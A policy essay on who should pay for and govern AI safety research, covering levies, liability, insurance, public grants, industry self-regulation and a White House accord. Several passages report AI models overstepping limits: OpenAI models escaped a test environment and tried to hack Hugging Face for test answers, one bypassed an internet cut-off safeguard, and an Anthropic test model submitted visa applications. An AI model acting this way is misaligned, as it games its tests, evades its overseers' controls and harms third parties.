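Gan studies a similar rule for computing. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, the company puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and reaches the end of the period in 18 months. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time, and the company uses the freed computing for safety, especially early on, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51% and a 25% chance falls to 14%. These figures come from a scenario built on other people's risk judgments, so they are not estimates of the real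 danger. But they suggest that the timing of safety spending matters as well as the amount, because early findings also reduce later risks.

A company can evade a fixed share by relabeling product work as safety research. The list in Bengio and colleagues' paper makes this fairly easy because it includes honesty, reliability in new situations and reducing bias, all of which customers also want. A company can also choose a convenient base for the percentage. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes OpenAI's 2023 pledge as 20% of its computing budget. Gan says the pledge covered 20% of the computing that OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. If a company's computing grows tenfold, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new one.

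### A levy

A levy takes money from the companies and lets someone else decide how to spend it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on data centers, chips, AI companies' revenue, and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). According to Gan, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. But the money could easily go elsewhere. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill that would spend the proceeds of a token tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

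Each kind of levy has loopholes. To reduce a tax on AI revenue, a company that sells AI together with office software can attribute most of the price to the software. Developers could reduce a tax on tokens by making each token longer, since they decide how to divide text into tokens. Chips are harder to disguise, but a company can install them in another country. Taxes on revenue or on tokens sold to customers also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

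A levy also gives companies a reason to cut their own research. In the example above, if the levy filled the gap by funding $2.5 billion of outside research, that would already be more than the $1.4 billion the company wanted, so the company would have no reason to spend anything itself. The levy would therefore have to raise the full $3.9 billion that society wants, just under 6% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

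The example exaggerates this effect by assuming that outside research can fully replace the company's own. But *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that extra work of the kind companies already do changes the overall level of safety very little, while more ambitious approaches can change it more. If so, a levy should mainly fund research that companies would not otherwise do.

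A flat levy does not reward a careful company. Trout criticizes the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund for this, since most of its income comes from a fixed tax per barrel, and considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout instead proposes a government charge that rises with each company's risk, with some of the proceeds going to safety work. This would give companies a reason to be careful, but it would require someone to measure each company's risk.

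### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has caused it, so no agency has to put a price on the risk beforehand. A company that expects to pay can look for the cheapest precautions itself. Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do, so good practice at a few companies can become a standard for the others. Unlike strict liability, this rule can also protect a careless industry since, as Trout observes, companies can limit their liability by keeping common standards low.

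Companies can also argue that a malicious user, or the business that built a product on their model, caused the harm. They can put a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little. Clear laws could block some of these escapes. In the example, a company with an even chance of avoiding payment spends $0.7 billion on safety, while one that is certain to pay spends $1.4 billion. But no liability rule can make a bankrupt company pay more than it has, so a $2.5 billion gap would remain.

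Friedman proposes that if a frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier companies would cover the rest, in proportion to how risky they were. Victims would get more money, and each company would have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. The company that caused the catastrophe would still lose no more than everything it had, so its incentive to be careful would still fall short unless its rivals could see what it was doing and put pressure on it. The companies might also need an exemption from antitrust law to make safety agreements.

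### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. Insurers would then have their own money at risk, and they could inspect developers, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse coverage. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its prices based on what it finds.

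Trout thinks that whether this would work for AI depends on the details. Under a loose requirement, the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives, and ordinary insurers would exclude the worst risks, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout would therefore apply the requirement only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes, set the minimum cover at about $2 billion, and ban captives that insure only their parent company. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of cover to cost about 6–10% of that amount a year, and the market to fail somewhere above $500 million.

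The government would then have to push the companies to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. A mutual could also pay for safety research that none of its members would fund alone, although it would have little reason to support ideas that don't apply to their existing products.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, but reports that the company did not fund the research. Trout also acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to hide information. Commercial insurance for one company seems to reach about $20 billion at most, a twentieth of what the company in the example could already lose, so insurance would have to work mainly through inspections and shared research.

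### Relabeling, steering and higher prices

Critics object that companies would relabel product work as safety research. This is a serious problem if companies spend a fixed share on safety research themselves, but a small one under a levy, because the money leaves the company. A stricter fixed-share rule might count only spending above a company's previous level, and only on projects whose results it publishes, but it would then give no credit for security research that is too dangerous to publish.

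Honest companies would also have trouble deciding which research counts as safety research. Gan notes that inspectors can measure computing and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. In Gan's model, committing a fixed share to safety research before anyone knows how well it works loses little, unless the research also speeds up AI development.

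Another objection is that companies would steer the research away from questions whose answers could delay their products. Whether funders influence findings in this way is an empirical question. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes pooled funding from frontier companies for outside assessments, and a similar fund could pay for research. The companies would also have to give researchers access to their models.

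Companies might also pass the cost on to customers. How much they can pass on depends on the form of the charge. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that pay for access to an AI model. A fee per token raises the cost of each use, so the businesses use less AI and produce less, while a fixed fee does not affect those decisions. A levy would probably work similarly, with customers bearing part of a tax per token and the company bearing most of a fixed charge.

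If AI carries a risk, a price that includes the cost of reducing it can be useful, because it discourages the least valuable uses. Gan finds that whether customers or capability research should give up computing for safety depends on how much customers gain when a company finishes its most advanced models sooner. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that taking the computing from capability research would hurt customers less than taking it from the services they use.

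### What companies already gain from safety

Companies can reply that they already have good commercial reasons to make their products safe. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* gives the example of seat belts. Ford offered them in 1956 for an extra $9 and gained no advantage over its competitors. Volvo introduced the three-point belt three years later, let other manufacturers use it, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

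Something similar happens with AI. Trout notes that chatbots' false statements discourage banks and other cautious customers, so a company that eliminated these errors would gain a large advantage. Tsoy finds that competition leads the businesses that use AI to spend more on its safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The company that supplies the AI may still spend too little, because it cannot charge for the full benefit of that spending. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

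The benefit also depends on the customer. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that businesses and governments will demand more safety than consumers, who often cannot judge the risks and do not bear all of them. When a company uses a model only for its own work, there is no customer to demand safety.

By the underinvestment model's rough estimate, if half of every dollar spent on safety came back as extra profit, the company in the example would spend $2.1 billion instead of $1.4 billion, which closes about a quarter of the gap. To reach society's $3.9 billion, the company would have to get back 92 cents of every dollar. Training a model to follow instructions may well return more than that. Research on rare catastrophes probably returns very little, because customers cannot see that a disaster has become less likely. Unlike a seat belt, which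 protects the person who buys the car, research that prevents an AI-assisted pandemic would mostly protect people who were never the developer's customers.

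## The case for paying with public money

Governments already use taxes to pay for protection that nobody can sell to individual customers, such as flood defenses and disease monitoring. Supporters of public funding want to treat AI safety the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and tried to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Aaron Dorshow of Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, which argues for public funding. He calls research on making AI reliable a "collective good" that the market will supply too slowly, because companies put competition first and the research is difficult, with uncertain returns. CNAS (2025) gave the White House milder advice, calling private investment essential but saying that some kinds of research will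 stay underfunded if commercial incentives alone guide funding decisions.

The other argument is that a company can cancel safety research it pays for or keep the results to itself. It has a reason to do so when the research finds that a safeguard doesn't work, because that finding can delay a product or frighten customers. A public funder has no product to protect, although a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may also dislike such findings.

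### What public money can buy

Repeating someone else's experiment rarely produces anything a company can sell, but it can change what people believe about a safeguard. The lie-detection study at the taxpayer-funded UK AISI showed that an earlier detector was less reliable than its creators had reported. The study's main result was also negative. A company selling a lie detector would have had little reason to pay for either finding.

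Public money can also support research that is far from any product. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues. They study how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users and whether designers could shape that behavior by making the system forget things. In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. If the method works, it may also be commercially useful.

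Universities need computing power as well as money for salaries, and a government can buy computing power for them to share, as it does with telescopes. It can also require the researchers it funds to publish, so that all developers, including small ones that could not afford the research, can use the results.

Governments don't always choose to fund AI safety research. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of AI grants from the US National Science Foundation, found that about 6% of the money went to robustness (reliability under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness.

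### Would a $10 billion program pay for itself?

RAND, a US research organization, examined a $10 billion national program in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a summary on the debate website Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), RAND used break-even analysis under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's dangers, its benefits and the program's costs.

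An ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of how much good the research will do, and nobody has a reliable one. Break-even analysis instead calculates the smallest benefit that would justify the cost, and people can then judge whether a benefit that large is believable. If a program costs C and a disaster would do harm H, the program breaks even when it lowers the probability of the disaster by C/H. If the research has a probability q of producing something that developers use, it has to lower the probability of the disaster by C/(q·H) when it succeeds.

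If the government spent $10 billion on research to prevent the $5 trillion cyberattack from the underinvestment example, the spending would equal 0.2% of the damage. Research that was certain to succeed would therefore break even by cutting the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.8%. If the research had a one-in-ten chance of success, it would need to cut the risk by 2 percentage points when it worked, which is impossible if the risk was only 1%.

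The table repeats the calculation for other disasters, using inputs that are not RAND's. The last row multiplies a US population of 340 million by roughly $10 million, which is the value of a life that US policymakers use, according to Jones.

| Disaster | Harm | Reduction needed if success is certain | Reduction needed if success has a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As costly as Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 8 percentage points | 80 percentage points |
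| Cyberattack in the example | $5 trillion | 0.2 | 2 |
| As costly as the coronavirus pandemic | $16 trillion | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Death of everyone in the United States | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

Whether the program is worth its cost depends almost entirely on how bad a disaster people think AI could cause. Those who take human extinction seriously will find it cheap under nearly any assumption about the research, but it is hard to justify as disaster prevention to someone who expects nothing worse than a single disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina.

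Public funding could still pay for itself in less dramatic ways. If AI failures cost the country $100 billion a year, reducing them by 1% for ten years would cover the cost. A rise in GDP of about 0.03% for a single year would also cover it, if more reliable AI let hospitals or power companies adopt the technology sooner. ARI emphasizes this kind of benefit.

Jones arrives at much larger sums, arguing that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how effective the spending is. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) reports Jones's comparison with the coronavirus pandemic, when, by Jones's estimate, the United States gave up around 4% of GDP to slow a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. This is good evidence that people will pay a lot to avoid death, but weaker evidence for funding a research program,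 because people had some idea of how staying at home would slow a virus and have much less idea of what $10 billion of safety research would achieve.

Better estimates of the harm, H, would help. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would improve the estimate of H but not the estimate of how well research works.

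Spending $10 billion would pass a break-even test equally well if the money came from a levy on developers, so the test doesn't settle who should pay. It also doesn't show that researchers could spend the money productively. *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts all US government spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, so the program would equal about three years of it. Coefficient Giving already thinks the field has too few people for its promising projects. A program that grew faster than the number of researchers might mostly raise their pay.

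### How the Alignment Project works

UK AISI's Alignment Project is a much smaller program that mixes public and private money. Its funding had grown from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies and venture investors, and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

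Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that nonprofits and universities typically receive grants, while companies may get venture capital in exchange for shares. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which UK AISI's "research sponsors" reviewed. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their plans with a sponsor. A separate panel then reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors did not sit on the panel, because they might have favored projects they had helped to design.

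UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and usually last between six months and two years. They can include cloud computing, credits for using commercial AI models, and advice from UK AISI's researchers. The funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after researchers report their progress, so a small group may need savings to get started.

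The rules make some benefits of public funding harder to get. UK AISI's *How to apply* says a proposal should go beyond "incremental improvements to existing work", which would probably exclude a straightforward replication. Researchers own what they develop, but the project gets a free license to use it. Any limits on publication depend on the funder and the project.

Companies can also keep some say over which research their money supports. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the British government may set their own terms. A contributing company could therefore favor research that suits it, which pooled funding is meant to prevent. The advisory board also has close ties to the field. Its members include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded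 LawZero, which won a grant. The advisory board guides the project's direction, but a separate selection board awards the money, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

### Government-funded safety companies

*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments go further than grants and set up companies that work only on safeguards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The companies would not be allowed to build AGI. They would develop secure test environments, automatic shutdown mechanisms and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, and would share their methods internationally. A charter like a central bank's would protect them from day-to-day politics, and boards of scientists, ethicists and civil society representatives would oversee them.

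Permanent organizations could keep a research team together longer than a one-year grant does, and they would have no product to rush to market. But according to the post, they would struggle to compete with frontier companies for staff, and safety research can overlap with work that makes AI more capable.

The proposal would also let these companies audit developers, order changes and block unsafe models. A company that designed a safeguard and then certified the models using it would be judging its own work, and might be slow to admit that the safeguard had failed. Governments could avoid this by having one organization do the research and another do the certification. The research organization would then need no legal powers, which would also make it easier to set up.

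### Subsidizing rich companies

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to make rich companies' products safer. Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 exceeded the cost of the whole program RAND examined. Supporters of public funding can reply that the research mainly benefits the people a disaster would have harmed. That is a reason for society to want the research, but a levy on developers could fund the same work. The case for public money is stronger where no company is clearly responsible, such as in basic theory or research on freely downloadable models that anyone can modify.

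Taxpayers also pay nothing if a company shifts computing power to safety research from serving customers or capability research, as in Gan's model. But the company still runs the safety research, so this doesn't provide a funder outside the company's control.

A related objection is that public grants could replace money companies would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. A levy carries the same risk, but the companies would at least have paid for the research that replaces their own. With public grants, taxpayers would pay for it, and the savings would in effect go to shareholders.

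Grants could also lead companies to spend more. A free method for detecting lies, for example, may prompt a company to pay staff to adapt it to its own models. ARI notes that research funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This is encouraging, but companies may be more willing to leave research on preventing rare disasters to the state, because it gives them much less to sell than basic biology, which helps them develop drugs.

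Funders can try to prevent crowding out. UK AISI's *Grants* says that proposals to its Challenge Fund should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Even if a university team meets that condition, a company may still drop a similar project after reading the team's results. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project complements its internal work, but outsiders cannot check this while companies publish so little about their safety budgets. A government could require companies to report their safety spending, and reduce their access to public support if that spending fell.

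### Access to models and unsteady budgets

Public money does not give researchers access to the most capable models. When the Alignment Project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of direct access to models' internal parameters and training data had limited UK AISI's own tests, and that any access companies gave was voluntary. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now advertises "priority access to top models" to potential staff. Grant holders can get credits for commercial models, but credits normally let a researcher only send a model questions and read its answers, not see what happens inside it.

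How much this matters depends on the project. Mathematical theory doesn't require a model, and researchers learned a lot from freely downloadable models in the lie-detection study. But those results may not hold for a more capable model, and researchers cannot find out how an unreleased model behaves by studying a different one. A grant to study an unreleased model is of little use unless the developer cooperates or is legally required to.

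Public budgets also change with governments and their priorities. In 2021, a US commission on AI and national security recommended raising non-defense AI research funding to $16 billion by the 2025 fiscal year, nearly five times what the government actually spent, according to CSIS. *Federal Budget Cuts Threaten to Decimate America’s AI Superiority*, an opinion piece from the University of Chicago's computer science department, cites a congressional committee's figure of 25–40% for the annual return on federally funded research. Even if correct, that figure is an average over many fields, and the government still proposed deep cuts.

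The Alignment Project has been unpredictable too. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university cannot easily hire permanent staff when funding is this uncertain. Governments can reduce the problem by committing several years of funding at once, but a later government can often undo the commitment.

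### Philanthropy as a third payer

Because philanthropists do not need to please shareholders or win elections, they can fund critics of both companies and governments, and support unpopular ideas for years before anyone else takes an interest. They also outspend governments in this field. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed about 17 times the Alignment Project's original £15 million.

ARI considers philanthropy too limited in funding and scope, and argues that only the federal government can support this research at the necessary scale and with enough consistency and diversity. The government could outspend any foundation, but so far it has not, and its support has been inconsistent. The argument is strongest on diversity, because most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving. If its staff underestimate a promising approach, the people working on it have few other funders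 to turn to. Researchers may also hesitate to criticize a funder on which most of their field depends.

Donors can also lose their money, as FTX did. If AI share prices fell, donors whose wealth is in frontier companies might have to give less just as the companies were cutting their own safety budgets. These donors gain when the companies grow quickly, so they may be reluctant to fund research that supports slowing down.

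Donors can pay for policy research as well as technical work. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, for example, draws on philanthropic gifts and RAND's own income, and RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. If a few donors support both the researchers and the people who advise governments on what to fund, a public program may end up with much the same priorities as those donors. The program would add more variety if its reviewers came from outside the field and chose projects by their own criteria. Even a modest program run that way could keep a line of research going after the largest foundation had turned it down.

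## The case for letting companies write their own rules

A government can fund safety research and still let companies write their own rules. Frontier AI companies already write most of the rules they follow, and many people in the industry and the Trump administration want that to continue. They argue that developers know their models best and can change a rule in weeks without waiting for a legislature. They also think companies have good reason to act on safety, because a scandal or a harsh law would badly hurt their business.

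### Knowledge and speed

A developer can test a model throughout its training, study its internal activity and see how its own staff use it, while an outside regulator usually sees the model late. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, telling reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into the models because they are so complex.

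Companies can also respond quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, and by the end of September six companies had promised controls to stop models from hacking other systems. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. This comparison overstates the companies' advantage, because a promise is much easier to write than a law that courts can enforce. Companies can also loosen their rules within weeks.

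Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the US government is badly placed to do better because Congress is slow and divided and technical definitions go out of date. City Journal quotes Gavoor's warning that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, for example, a legal threshold of 10^25 operations will miss some of those models until someone amends it.

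Federal agencies have also lost power in the courts. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It also let newly affected companies challenge old rules, and gave defendants a right to a jury in some cases where an agency used to impose fines itself. An AI agency could therefore expect long lawsuits over any rule that rested on a broad or old statute. Gavoor concludes that self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term. This prediction is about what the government can manage, and companies could still write bad rules.

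City Journal, which the free-market Manhattan Institute publishes, goes further and argues that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI. It points out that Congress took 50 years after the Wright brothers' first flight to create a national aviation regulator. But Congress required pilots to have licenses in 1926, 23 years after that flight.

Developers do not know everything that matters, either. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists US government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. A developer may know how well its model answers questions about a virus but not which groups are trying to obtain one.

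A company can also ignore what its own staff know. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. According to the report, executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If that is right, OpenAI had the knowledge to prevent the incident, but the people who could have acted on it also had products to launch. An outside regulator would have known less, but it would not have had a launch date to meet.

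### What self-restraint is worth to a company

Gavoor argues that credible self-regulation can make economic sense for frontier AI companies. When an industry regulates itself well, legislators have less reason to step in, so companies adopt voluntary rules partly to avoid worse ones.

As an invented example, suppose a harsh law would cost each of six companies $2 billion. Each company can adopt serious controls for $200 million, which lowers the chance of the law by 4 percentage points. If all six do, the chance falls by 24 points, which saves each company $480 million on average, or $280 million after paying for the controls. But a company that drops out saves $200 million and loses only $80 million, because the other five companies' controls still lower the chance by 20 points.

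The companies therefore need a way to hold each other to the bargain, and the threat of a law has to be real. If the law had a 10% chance of passing, removing that chance would be worth $200 million to each company, the same amount the controls cost. If a $20 million set of controls impressed legislators as much as the $200 million set, companies would do best to choose the cheaper one.

In September 2026 the threat of federal legislation looked weak. Duball reports that Trump opposed it and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on it "elusive". Companies had more to fear from states and lawsuits. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Legal costs fall mainly on the company that causes the harm, so each company has a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not.

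Gavoor wants the federal government to act as a backstop, partly by buying AI only from companies that meet certain benchmarks. Congress could later turn the industry's standards into federal law and use that law to override state laws that conflict with each other or go too far. Such preemption would benefit companies that now face different rules in different states.

It could also let companies write the law while avoiding stricter state laws. City Journal approvingly likens Gavoor's plan to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", but a critic could use the same phrase against it. In response to this concern, Gavoor proposes building safeguards into the industry body, including transparent procedures and fair hearings for the companies it accuses.

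### The White House accord

The main test of this approach so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one of signatures. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

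According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signers agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. They set no dates at first. In December, they and the White House's AI task force agreed on the deadlines in the table, according to Stan.

| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline |
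|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop it from accessing other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
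| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Banks organize their risk controls similarly, so that the people who run a control are not the only ones who judge it. If an engineer at an AI company misses a flaw, the internal team or the auditor may catch it, and the directors can order a repair even if it delays a product.

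The weakness is that each company sets its own minimum standards, and it can hire its auditor a month before it has set them. Two companies could both pass their audits even if one had much stricter controls. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes the related criticism that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, hold back a model that fails or report an incident to the government.

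The accord also would not have required much change when the companies signed it, because they had already adopted several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. For example, the leading companies already had internal safeguards, including one that should have cut off the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face hack from the internet, which the model bypassed.

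The accord was described as "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the agency most likely to matter here because it can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. A voluntary commitment can therefore have some legal force, but only if the FTC brings a case and can show that the promise was specific enough to break.

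Rugaber and colleagues quote a passage from the accord that leaves room for stronger rules over time: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

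In the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A supporter of self-regulation can reasonably hold both views, since the accord settles who should check a company's controls but not what good controls are.

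The White House soon sounded less relaxed. In October the leaders of the government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that late notification of incidents and poor corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures.

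The task force neither made nor discussed any new rules at its first official meeting on October 15. It gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Until a law requires reporting, officials who want to punish a late report will have to rely on public criticism, the government's power as a customer, or laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

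### A standards body of the companies' own

A plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could supply the common standards the accord lacks. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the companies intend to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

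The companies modeled the new authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for broker-dealers, but unlike FINRA, it would have no government supervisor. They originally wanted federal oversight but changed the plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

As of late September, the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they had not specified what enforcement powers it would have. Even if they meet that timetable, most of the accord's signers will probably have hired their first auditors before the authority can certify any.

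Certification could still make a large difference later. An auditor that depends on one company for its income may hesitate to criticize it, but a certifier could discourage this by withdrawing its approval from auditors who are too lenient. This works only if the certifier is willing to offend the companies that fund it. The authority's three founders would be among the first companies whose auditors it had to judge, so its independence would depend heavily on who sits on its board and whether the founders can remove them.

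### The Paris Call and review before release

Some companies have made promises to other governments too. On November 9, 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with six countries, among them France and Canada. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

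Sharing alerts may be the most useful of these promises. If one company finds that its model can escape a common type of test environment, the others can check their own models the same week, without waiting for a regulator to learn the details. The promise to allow outside testing applies only "where appropriate", so each company decides when outsiders may test its models, which makes that promise almost impossible to break.

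The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta had also refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said then that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

Delay is the main practical argument against letting outsiders review a model before release. Trump's executive order on previews of new models called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). If a company replaces its best model every four months, a thirty-day wait uses a quarter of the model's time as the newest one. The delay is shorter if the government tests the model while the company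 is still running its own tests.

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also argued that freely downloadable models should be safer because many people can examine them. Thousands of researchers with no deadline may well find more flaws than a government team with thirty days. But a developer cannot recall a downloaded model, so the flaws researchers find remain in every copy that nobody updates. For models that could help someone make a biological weapon, that is a strong reason to test before release. Zuckerberg's argument also does not support skipping review of a model that Meta keeps closed, because outside researchers cannot freely examine it after release.

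Meta accepted some outside scrutiny when it signed the White House accord and agreed to hire an auditor to examine its controls. The auditor reports on whether the controls work, but Meta still decides when to release a model.

### What rivals may agree on

Gavoor's concern about antitrust law starts with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat a deal among rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and judge most other agreements by their effect on competition. Companies therefore take on fairly little legal risk by sharing a method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks. But if they agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might see that as a deal to limit output.

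A good purpose is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Encouragement from the White House does not remove the antitrust risk either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that officials' approval could not protect a price agreement that Congress had not exempted.

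Deutscher quotes the accord's signers as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Leaving the decision to each company has a legal advantage. A company that decides alone to delay a model makes no agreement with anyone, so the Sherman Act's ban does not apply. The signers also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and they will have to be more careful about what they discuss at those meetings. They could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, but a favorable answer would not stop a private company from suing, so only Congress can give them reliable protection.

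OpenAI has since proposed an agreement that would come much closer to the legal line. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

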